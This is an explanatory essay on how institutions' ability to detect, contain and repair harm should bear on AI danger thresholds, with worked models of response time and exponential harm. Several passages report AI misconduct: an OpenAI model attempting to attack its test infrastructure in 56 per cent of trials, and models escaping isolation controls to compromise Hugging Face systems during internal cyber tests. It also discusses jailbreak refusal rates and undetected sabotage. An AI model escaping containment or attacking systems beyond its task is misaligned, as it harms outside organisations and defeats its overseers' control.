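# How the capacity of institutions to respond affects which AI capabilities are dangerous

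## What it means for danger to depend on the ability to respond

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, regardless of where the system is used. Developers and governments mostly judge whether a capability is dangerous by testing the system, but the harm that follows also depends on the deployment environment, meaning the country, sector or organisation in which people use the system or feel its effects. Response capacity is the ability of people in that environment to notice trouble quickly, trace it to its source, stop it and repair the damage. Where response capacity is weak, a capability that would be a nuisance elsewhere can do great harm.

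The automated discovery of software flaws is a convenient example because governments and companies measure how long part of the response takes. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, which used to be the slow part of the work. An attacker with a similar model can search for the same flaws, so the danger depends heavily on how long each one stays unpatched.

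British public bodies now fix security flaws faster than they used to. A central monitoring service scans 6,000 of them and alerts the organisation responsible when it finds a weakness. The UK government reported in *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (2026) that the median time to fix flaws in domain-name records, the internet's address book, was 8 days, down from 50 before the service existed. For other flaws, the median fell from 53 days to 32. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers have already exploited, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. These medians cover different kinds of flaw, so they can't be used to rank organisations. The British figures also count only the time after an alert, not how long the flaw existed before it was detected.

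Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker using AI has a 1 per cent chance each day of breaking in through a flaw that is still open. Over 8 days the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. Over 50 days, the old British median, it is about 39 per cent, and over 87 days about 58 per cent. The attacker's AI system is the same in every case. If each break-in does the same harm, the expected harm in the slowest place is more than seven times that in the fastest. This result depends on the daily chance staying constant. If attackers did nearly all their damage in the first day or two after discovering a flaw, a place that patches in 8 days would fare hardly better than one that takes 87, because both would patch too late to prevent most of the damage.

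### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

Disaster researchers have long separated the thing that strikes from the condition of the place it strikes. Government experts agreed a standard vocabulary in the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). A hazard, in their terms, is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of the people, buildings and other assets that lie where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more susceptible to it. Coping capacity is the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. Disaster risk is the loss that could occur over a given period, and it depends on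 all of these:

risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity)

The experts gave no formula for *f*, so an assessor can use the expression to decide which factors to consider, but not how much weight to give each one.

For software flaws, the hazard is an attack through a flaw, and the exposure is every system the attacker can reach that runs the faulty software. Vulnerability includes conditions such as a hospital's dependence on old equipment that nobody can update. Coping capacity includes the team that isolates infected machines and the backups staff use to restore data. Security engineers call the flaw itself a "vulnerability", so "flaw" is the clearer word for it when a text uses both meanings.

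The UN definition of a hazard also excludes armed conflict, so it would not cover a wartime cyberattack. Researchers on AI risk use the term more broadly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for comparing countries by indicators, applies the same vocabulary to deliberate cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

Gandhi and colleagues add a term that the UN list lacks, adaptive capacity, which covers the policies and other measures by which a society plans for a risk and adjusts to it over the medium and long term, so that the harm becomes less likely or less severe. Coping capacity is what a society can draw on immediately after a shock. They count the rate at which organisations install patches as coping capacity, and the supply of future security specialists as adaptive capacity. On that division, the British monitoring service strengthens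 coping capacity, while the new government profession for cybersecurity staff, which ministers launched alongside it, is an investment in adaptive capacity. The two can conflict, because coping tends to mean restoring the system that existed before the shock, while adapting may mean replacing it.

Gandhi and colleagues concede that vulnerability and coping capacity can overlap, since a country's poor health services might count both as a background weakness and as a lack of means to respond. They considered removing the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if nobody mounted a meaningful response, but rejected this definition because it would be hard to put into practice. An assessor who uses the ordinary definitions therefore has to avoid counting the same weakness twice.

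### Capability, danger and danger threshold

A capability belongs to the AI system and the person using it, while its danger is the harm to expect from it in a particular deployment environment. A laboratory test can show that a model finds a certain class of software flaw, but not how many hospitals run the affected software or how soon they will install the fix. Gandhi and colleagues therefore hold that pre-release capability tests, though central to developers' safety policies, are limited predictors of risk.

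A danger threshold is the level of capability above which a developer or government decides that release or further development needs stronger safeguards or is unacceptable. Setting one requires choosing how much expected harm to tolerate, and the United Nations experts note that what people regard as an acceptable risk depends on existing social, economic, political, cultural, technical and environmental conditions. Two governments may thus set different thresholds for the same capability because they expect different amounts of harm, or because they expect the same amount and disagree about whether to accept it. Better evidence about response times can settle only the first kind of disagreement, so a reviewer who finds two thresholds far apart should ask which kind explains the gap.

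### From development to impact

Dividing the path from a capability to its harm into stages helps show where institutions can intervene. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people to get into a company's systems.

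| Stage | In the spear-phishing example | What people can do just before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a new general-purpose model | Leave harmful capabilities out, or train the model to refuse more harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, criminals among them | Release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the terms of service |
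| Use | A criminal automates the writing of spear-phishing messages | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to obtain |
| Initial harm | A message succeeds and the criminal reaches sensitive information | Defence: train staff, flag suspect emails, restrict access to a few people who need a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and more people die | Remedy: keep misleading documents on the servers, or give staff with unwritten know-how less reason to work for that state |

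Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two stages, development and diffusion, capability-modifying. They call measures at the last three stages, avoidance, defence and remedy, adaptation. Adaptation means lowering the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Holding these fixed makes the framework useful for comparing countries. If anyone can download a model's trained parameters, its development and diffusion are the same in every country, so any difference in harm between countries must arise at the last three stages.

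Bernardi and colleagues class punishing a criminal as avoidance, even though it happens after the harm, because the main purpose of a penalty is to deter the next offender. The remedies in their example come late in the chain but need early preparation. The misleading documents work only if they are on the server before the thief arrives.

The stages suit misuse better than accidents. An AI system that acts without anyone's instruction may have no user, so Bernardi and colleagues suggest "operation" as the more general word for the third stage. What counts as the initial harm is partly a matter of choice, so they advise choosing one use, harm or impact of concern and working out the other stages from there. If the concern is unauthorised access to a power company's computers, for instance, an assessor can list the uses of AI that might lead to it, such as spear phishing or getting an insider's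 help, and then the damage that might follow.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the same stages to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They offer the framework to help people think of possible responses and make no claim about the merits of the measures they list, so their examples are not evidence that a given measure works. They argue that a society must repeatedly identify and assess risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out those responses and measure the effect. Institutions can fail at the last step even when everyone knows the facts, as when governments took decades to act on smoking. With AI, a delay may do more damage, because some harms become permanent if they go unchecked even for a while.

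### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom gave an earlier, starker version of the idea that a technology's danger depends on the institutions around it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, no government could have removed the materials from circulation, and in a large enough population somebody would have used it. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, and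 Bostrom attributes this to luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. First, states lack the surveillance and policing to reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act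 largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Ease of use and destructive power trade off against each other in this account. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to produce a weapon. If they make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive and civilisation might carry on. If they make a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. Policing that may be just good enough for the nuclear device is hopeless against the biological agent, even though the skill, labour and institutions are the same in both cases.

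Bostrom wants states to be able to intercept attacks while they are being prepared, which Bernardi and colleagues would class as avoidance and which differs from response capacity in the usual sense. He thinks deterrence would be inadequate for the worst technologies even if every culprit were certain to be caught, because the people of most concern do not mind being caught. A country could therefore be excellent at tracing attackers and gain little safety from it. He also doubts that states could build the necessary capacity after the danger became apparent. They might have only hours or days of warning, a surveillance system would take many years to build, and several decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited nuclear disarmament. States could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, although Bostrom admits that its existence may make oppression more likely. He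 does not decide whether that risk is worth taking.

He does not try to prove the hypothesis either. He regards its truth as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. For someone judging a particular capability, the hypothesis is mainly useful as a limiting case. Responding to a software flaw some days sooner can protect many of the systems at risk. A black ball may leave nothing for a response to save, and in that case a fast recovery plan does not justify a higher threshold. Most of the practical work is finding out how close a capability comes to being a black ball.

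### Steps in judging a capability

An assessor first decides whether response capacity should count in the danger threshold at all. If it should, the assessor calculates how fast the harm would grow and how much delay the place can tolerate. The assessor then examines the response itself: how soon people would notice the harm and trace it, whether they could contain it and repair exposed systems, whether officials have the authority and staff to act, and what public health services and oversight of computing power would add. Next, the assessor compares the place with others, and compares the time it needs to prepare with the time left before the capability spreads. Only then does the assessor have a basis for setting a threshold and deciding what to do about countries with less capacity.

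## Deciding whether response capacity should count in a danger threshold

A danger threshold can be based on capability alone, on capability and the developer's safeguards, or on those two plus society's capacity to respond. The choice determines what evidence an assessor must collect and who can check it.

| The threshold rests on | What the assessor must measure | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
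| Capability alone | What the model can do with its refusals removed and the best available tools attached | Government testers and outside evaluators with access to the model; for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), anybody with enough computing power |
| Capability and the developer's safeguards | Also how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, how fast monitors catch misuse, and how hard the model is to steal | The developer's staff, and any outsiders the developer admits |
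| Both of these and society's response capacity | Also how soon people outside the company would notice harm, trace it, stop it and recover | No single body: network owners, health agencies, police and regulators each hold part of the evidence |

Capability looks like the easiest of these to measure, since a tester needs only the model. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes tests that aim to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, along with the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get more from a finished model.

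For cyber capability, even a test of this kind depends partly on how strong defences are when it is run. The framework's lower level, High, applies if a model can, for example, automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The upper level, Critical, applies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If the owners of those systems hardened them further, the same model could fall back below the threshold.

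OpenAI also counts its own safeguards. A model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By 1 September it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

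Those safeguards included training the model to refuse, using monitoring that can halt a task, and limiting the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders. On a set of attempts to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the remaining 8.5 per cent is tolerable depends partly on the other safeguards and partly on how fast hospitals, banks and power companies make repairs once an attacker gets through. *Path to Astra* does not estimate how fast they would. Early access should improve defenders' response, but OpenAI gives no measurement of the effect.

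OpenAI does most of the checking itself. A Safety Advisory Group of its own leaders reviews the evidence, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework provides for outside tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible. The company went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, meaning whether they behave as intended. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. Without a stated failure rate, outside reviewers can inspect a safeguard but can't check whether it meets one.

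### How existing rules treat speed, reversibility and preparedness

OpenAI considers society's response capacity earlier, when it decides which capabilities to track. It sets a threshold for a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which are based partly on a framework by Meta. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and tests of the model must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the severe harms are "immediately felt" or are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible ...".

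Whether a remedy is feasible depends on who has to apply it. A hospital with recent backups and a trained team can restore its records, but one without them may not. OpenAI does not say whose resources count. It does not track a capability if the harm is slow and society can repair it. An immediate harm meets its test even if people could repair it later, so response capacity can take a capability off the list only when the harm is slow.

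After that stage, response capacity has little role. When judging a release, the Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other developers' models. Some of the risk descriptions do mention society. At the Critical biological level, OpenAI notes that a new agent could kill millions of people "with few available societal safeguards".

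Persuasion shows how much can depend on the selection stage. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but argues that no society-level response could cope with persuasion at the Critical level of the previous framework. It adds that a company should measure such risks long before they become problems. This objection seems right, at least about the order of work, because OpenAI handed part of the response to society without first showing that society could carry it out.

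The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has a safety chapter that requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify further risks, signatories consider, among other things, whether a harm could arrive faster than anyone can mitigate it and whether it would be permanent or take extraordinary effort to undo. The chapter also lists the balance between offence and defence as a possible source of risk. When signatories decide whether to accept a risk, however, they must use tiers defined by the model's capabilities, while other measures are optional. The Code therefore includes society's preparedness in the risk analysis without specifying how much it should count in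 the decision.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Code and a Californian law, so the framework covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The threshold affects how much a response can contribute. A health service might be able to keep an outbreak below thousands of deaths but have no chance of keeping it below 50.

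One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage, so whether an act is irreversible depends on how well people are watching. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to harm and recommend early detection and response measures to policymakers, but it does not offer this preparedness as a reason for weaker safeguards. Its regular risk reports assess the risk that remains after the company's own mitigations and explain whether the benefits justify it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise ties the developer's mitigations to "critical capability levels", at which a model without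 them may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Safety frameworks change quickly. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing framework dates from 2023. OpenAI nevertheless applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra in September, so a reviewer should check which version governed a given decision.

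### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave defences a more explicit role in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted to know how much risk the release of an open-weight model adds to what exists without it, and proposed an analysis in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
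3. Describe the defences that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps are questions about response capacity. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if email filters and bank checks stop even well-written ones. It may add a lot if those defences work only because most fraudulent emails are clumsy, and the assessor must then ask how long better checks would take to introduce. Kapoor and colleagues examined the automated discovery of software flaws and concluded that open models added little risk at the time. Such a conclusion can quickly go out of date, as Astra's 2026 results show. In OpenAI's assessment, experts saw Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser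 and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

Developers use "marginal risk" in a narrower sense. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Neither company's test covers how well institutions can respond, such as whether a hospital can restore its records. A second dangerous model could therefore pass because a first one exists, even in a country with no defence against either.

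Repeated use of the narrower test could also let total risk rise gradually, because each release may seem to add little compared with the one before. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. OpenAI's "net new" test also offers partial protection, because its 2021 baseline does not rise with each release. An assessor who receives a marginal-risk argument should ask what the risk is being compared with, and whether the comparison includes the defences of the people who would be harmed.

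### Arguments for counting response capacity

The main argument for counting response capacity is that a capability test leaves out much of what determines harm. OpenAI's tests illustrate how much the setting can matter. The company gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard cyber tasks in a simulated environment, without its usual safeguards, to see whether it would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. It tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests. OpenAI cautions that the figure describes those conditions and not normal use. This is evidence about a developer's safeguards, not society's, but the setting also matters outside the company, where institutions may respond to the same attack with prompt repairs or none.

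Response capacity is hard to estimate, so including it in a danger threshold may add another error. But anyone who sets a single capability level for all places is already implicitly assuming some typical ability to respond, and others can't check that assumption unless it is written down.

A threshold that ignores response capacity will also be too strict for some organisations and too loose for others. If it is strict enough to protect an organisation that takes three months to repair a flaw, it will keep useful tools from one that takes a week, and if it is set for the faster organisation, it will leave the slower one in danger. Erring on the strict side may be right for many capabilities, but in cybersecurity it creates a safety risk of its own, because defenders use the same capability to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch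 than it ultimately intends, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. The risk of hindering defenders is much smaller for a capability with little protective use, such as detailed help with producing a biological weapon.

### Arguments against, and how far they can be answered

Developers have an interest in believing that somebody else will catch the harm, so they may count defences that do not exist. Their own defences can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built those controls and could inspect them at any time, whereas it knows far less about the defences of, for example, a regional hospital abroad.

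A simple calculation shows what such a mistake costs. Let *H* be the harm if nobody responds, *e* the share of it that a working response prevents, and *q* the probability that the response works at all. Then:

expected harm = H × (1 − q × e)

If the harm without a response, *H*, is 100 and a working response prevents 90 per cent of it, an assessor who assumes the response will work expects a harm of 10. If the response works only half the time, the expected harm is 55, more than five times as much. The remedy is to count a response only once people have demonstrated it in a real event or a realistic exercise, not when it is only planned or promised. This answers most of the objection, although a defence that worked against last year's attack may fail against a new one.

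Capacity can also decline after release. A government may cut a budget, trained staff may leave, or attackers may catch up. OpenAI describes the current advantage of cyber defenders as a "defender's window" that may be temporary. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can deal with this by making approval conditional. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. It could include a minimum speed of repair among those conditions and restrict access if repairs fell behind. This does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. For those, an assessor should count only the capacity that will last as long as people use the model, which will often be close to none.

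Verifying response capacity is a harder problem. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly about what makes a good risk assessment, and including evidence from outside the company makes agreement harder still. A ministry might exaggerate its readiness to get access to a model, and a company might accept the exaggeration to gain a market. Records can show how long a repair took after a warning, but whether two agencies would cooperate in a crisis may stay unknown until one happens. The sensible rule is to require proof from whoever wants credit for response capacity. This will sometimes penalise a well-prepared place that keeps poor records, which seems unavoidable.

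Finally, a shared threshold is simpler to enforce. A regulator can run one set of tests and apply one limit, whereas developers and governments could argue for years about how strong society's defences are. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. These are strong reasons to keep a common capability level as the trigger for review, but weaker reasons to ignore response capacity during the review, when the assessor decides which safeguards to require and who may use the model. Whether countries should set different thresholds is a separate question.

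On balance, response capacity should count in a danger threshold, but relaxing safeguards should require more proof than strengthening them. Credible signs of a weak response should be enough to justify stronger safeguards. A strong response should justify weaker ones only if demonstrated results show that it works, and only for some harms.

### Harms for which response capacity should carry little weight

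The formula above also shows where a good response cannot justify much. Suppose an authority will tolerate an expected harm of *T*. The response must then satisfy:

q × e ≥ 1 − T/H

If the harm without a response would be 10 times the tolerable amount, the response must prevent 90 per cent of it on average. Some well-run services might be able to show that they can do this. If the harm would be 1,000 times the tolerable amount, the response must prevent 99.9 per cent of it, and no exercise or past event could establish such reliability for an event that has never happened. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that a response will work can rely on it only if the harm without it would be at most 20 times the tolerable amount, even if a working response would prevent all of the harm.

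Recovery is impossible when a harm is irreversible, so only early detection and containment can help. Institutions can respond to a slow, irreversible process if they notice it before the point of no return, but a fast one leaves them almost no time. When a harm is fast but reversible, such as an attack that shuts down a payment system for a day, the threshold should give considerable weight to good backups.

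By this reasoning, response capacity should do little to relax a threshold for novel biological agents that spread between people, sabotage that people are unlikely to notice, or AI that improves itself faster than its overseers can follow. At the Critical level for biology and for self-improvement, OpenAI requires further development to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the rule does not allow public preparedness to substitute for them. Preparedness still matters, since a quick response to an outbreak saves lives even when it cannot save everyone. Governments should pay for preparedness without treating it as permission to release the capability.

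Losses from fraud, most data theft and many attacks on ordinary software are often recoverable, and these attacks are frequent enough to provide real evidence about how well institutions respond. An authority can therefore reasonably consider a record of quick repair when deciding which safeguards to require. However, the category of capability is not enough to decide this, because the harm also depends on the target. An attack on a hospital's intensive-care unit may exploit the same flaw as an attack on a payment system, but it can kill patients, and restoring the hospital's systems from a backup cannot reverse those deaths.

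## Calculating how much harm builds up before a response takes effect

An effective response may still come too late to prevent much harm. How much it prevents depends mainly on how fast the harm grows and how long people take to stop it. The model below relates these two factors, using illustrative numbers. *T* is the response time, measured from the start of a harmful event until the harm stops growing, and *L* is the most harm an authority will tolerate.

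### Adding up the response time

People have to detect the event, attribute it (establish which AI system, operator or attacker caused it), authorise a measure and carry it out. Some of this work can run in parallel, so:

T = detection + attribution + authorisation + action − overlap

Suppose detection takes 6 days, attribution 4, authorisation 2 and action 4, for a total of 16 days. If lawyers prepare the authorisation during the last two days of attribution, *T* is 14 days. If nobody needs to know the culprit before acting, attribution is not counted and *T* is 12 days.

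Whether containment can start before attribution depends on what the measure acts on. Technicians can disconnect an infected machine without knowing who is behind the attack, but a developer must identify an attacker's account before suspending it. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied how to contain worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. They argue that recognising a worm well enough to block it is far easier than understanding how it works, let alone writing a patch. Their "reaction time" includes the time needed to detect the malicious activity, inform every participant and activate the block, but not the time needed for attribution.

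### Exponential harm in two countries

Harm that spreads from each affected system to others tends to grow exponentially at first. If *H₀* systems are compromised at the start and the number grows at a rate *r* per day, the total when growth stops is:

H(T) = H₀ × exp(rT)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and the harm doubles every 0.693/*r* days. Setting the total equal to the limit *L* gives the highest growth rate a country can tolerate:

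r* = ln(L/H₀) / T

This example compares a country that responds in 14 days with one that needs 60. Both start with 10 compromised systems and have a limit of 100,000.

| | Fast country | Slow country |
|---|---|---|
| Response time *T* | 14 days | 60 days |
| Highest tolerable growth rate *r** | 0.66 per day | 0.15 per day |
| Shortest tolerable doubling time | about 1.05 days | about 4.5 days |
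| Result if the harm doubles every 2 days | Growth stops at 1,280 systems | Harm passes the limit on about day 27 |

The slow country passes its limit more than a month before its response takes effect. Raising that limit from 100,000 compromised systems to a million would reduce the shortest doubling time it can tolerate only from 4.5 days to 3.6, while halving its response time would cut that doubling time in half. An assessor should therefore put more effort into estimating *r* and *T* than into settling the exact limit.

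Moore and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated worms modelled on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in 2001. Networks had to start filtering traffic within 18 minutes to limit a worm that probes 100 addresses a second to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines, and within about 2 minutes if the worm was ten times as fast. Blocking the addresses of infected machines contained Code-Red only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, whereas filtering by content still worked if it took up to 2 hours, because one signature blocks every copy of the worm.

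The formula assumes that the response stops all growth, which is optimistic. In one simulation, the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, covering 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. A worm probing 100 addresses a second could still reach at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day, even if the providers reacted in under a second. In the two-country example, suppose the fast country's response cuts the growth rate by 90 per cent. The harm then doubles every 20 days instead of every 2, and still passes the limit on about day 140 unless staff repair the affected systems first.

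### Why an average response time misleads

Response times vary from one event to the next, and with exponential harm a slow response costs far more than an equally fast one saves. If *T* roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then:

expected harm = H₀ × exp(r × mean T) × exp(r²σ²/2)

Suppose the fast country's response times have a mean of 14 days and a standard deviation of 5 days. If harm doubles every 2 days, the last factor is about 4.5, so the expected harm is about 5,700 systems, compared with 1,280 if the response always took exactly 14 days. Half of that expected harm comes from the slowest 4 per cent of responses. The factor rises steeply with the growth rate. If harm doubled every day, the factor would be about 400 for the same spread in response times, as long as nothing else limited the growth.

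This is a problem for anyone who puts a published median into the formula, because a median doesn't show how slow the slowest cases are. It also affects the tolerable growth rate. The fast country's doubling time of 1.05 days is based on its mean response time, so about half of its responses would be too late at that growth rate. An assessor who wants 95 per cent of responses to arrive in time needs to use 22 days instead of 14, which raises the shortest tolerable doubling time to 1.7 days.

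Growth also varies. After four hours, the simulated Code-Red worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but an estimate that covered 95 outbreaks in 100 had to allow for up to 80 per cent. Moore and colleagues used the 95 per cent figure throughout because a system designed for the average case would fail regularly. Even a normal distribution of response times may be too optimistic, because a few real responses can take months. With a longer-tailed distribution such as the lognormal, the exponential formula gives an infinite expected harm, and only the finite number of systems limits it.

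### Harm that grows in other ways

If the number of compromised systems doubled every 2 days for 60 days, the slow country would have more than 10 billion of them. That result is absurd because growth slows as the hazard runs out of new systems to reach. An assessor should therefore decide which growth pattern fits the hazard before using any formula.

| Pattern | Harm at time *T* | Example |
|---|---|---|
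| Linear | H₀ + aT, where *a* is the harm added each day | A fraud group that robs a steady number of people |
| Exponential | H₀ × exp(rT) | The early spread of a worm |
| Saturating | K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × exp(−rT)), where *K* is everything the hazard can reach | A worm that runs out of vulnerable machines |
| Instantaneous | *K*, whatever the value of *T* | An attack that destroys its target at once |

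If harm grows linearly with response time, the slow country can tolerate about 1,700 new compromised systems a day and the fast country about 7,100. These limits are inversely proportional to the countries' response times, and using the mean response time gives the correct expected harm.

Responding faster prevents little harm if the response still comes after most targets have been hit. Suppose a million systems are exposed and the harm doubles every 2 days until it begins to run out of targets. Cutting the response time from 60 days to 50 would save fewer than 3,000 systems, because nearly all the harm has already happened by day 50. Cutting it from 30 days to 20 would save about 237,000. A country that responds slowly may therefore see almost no benefit from its first improvements, and an assessor who gives credit for each day saved will overrate those improvements.

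If the harm is instantaneous, response time is irrelevant, since all of it has happened before anyone can act. Many attacks fall between this and steady growth: the damage comes all at once, but at an uncertain time after the break-in. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, treats this as a race. The defender prevents the harm only if detection and mitigation together take less time than the attacker needs. In its simplest version, the times to harm and to detection are random and independent, with constant average rates *α* and *γ*, and mitigation takes a fixed time *m*:

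chance of prevention = γ/(α + γ) × exp(−αm)

In the paper's example, the attacker needs 50 seconds on average and the defender detects the attack in 10. If mitigation is immediate, the defender wins 83 per cent of the time, but a 30-second delay cuts this to 46 per cent. With that delay, even instant detection would raise the chance only to 55 per cent, so faster detection can't make up for slow mitigation.

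### Prevention, response and resilience

When a response can't arrive in time, protection has to come from what people do beforehand and from their ability to recover. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive and rebuild. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all of them:

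p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that a catastrophe occurs, *g* the probability that it then becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. (This *e* is unrelated to the share of harm that a response prevents.) If each is 10 per cent, the probability of extinction is 0.1 per cent. An assessor can use the same structure for lesser harms by replacing extinction with another outcome, such as the permanent loss of a country's health records.

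For harm that spreads, the response-time model gives an estimate of *g*, the chance that the response fails. Harm that doubles every 2 days reaches the limit in 26.6 days. With the variation in response times assumed above, the fast country has about a 0.6 per cent chance of taking longer than that, while the slow country would almost always take longer.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by how they grow. "Large" risks, such as an asteroid strike, are already global when people can first react, so money is better spent on prevention and resilience. "Leverage" risks grow in a few big jumps, for instance when attackers hit a weak point in global infrastructure. Defenders have few chances to intervene but gain a great deal from blocking even one jump. "Cascading" risks grow in many moderate steps, as epidemics do, and usually give the most opportunity to respond. For these, Cotton-Barratt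 and colleagues recommend early detection and standing teams, with plans that can be carried out quickly and that the hazard itself cannot disable. Instructions for a power cut, for example, should not be stored only on computers.

They also advise comparing relative improvements, because halving any of the three probabilities halves the total. This comparison can count against spending on faster response. If the slow country cut its average response time from 60 days to 40, with the same 5-day spread as the fast country, it would still almost always miss the 26.6-day limit. Unless it can bring its average much closer to that limit, it may do better to invest in prevention or resilience.

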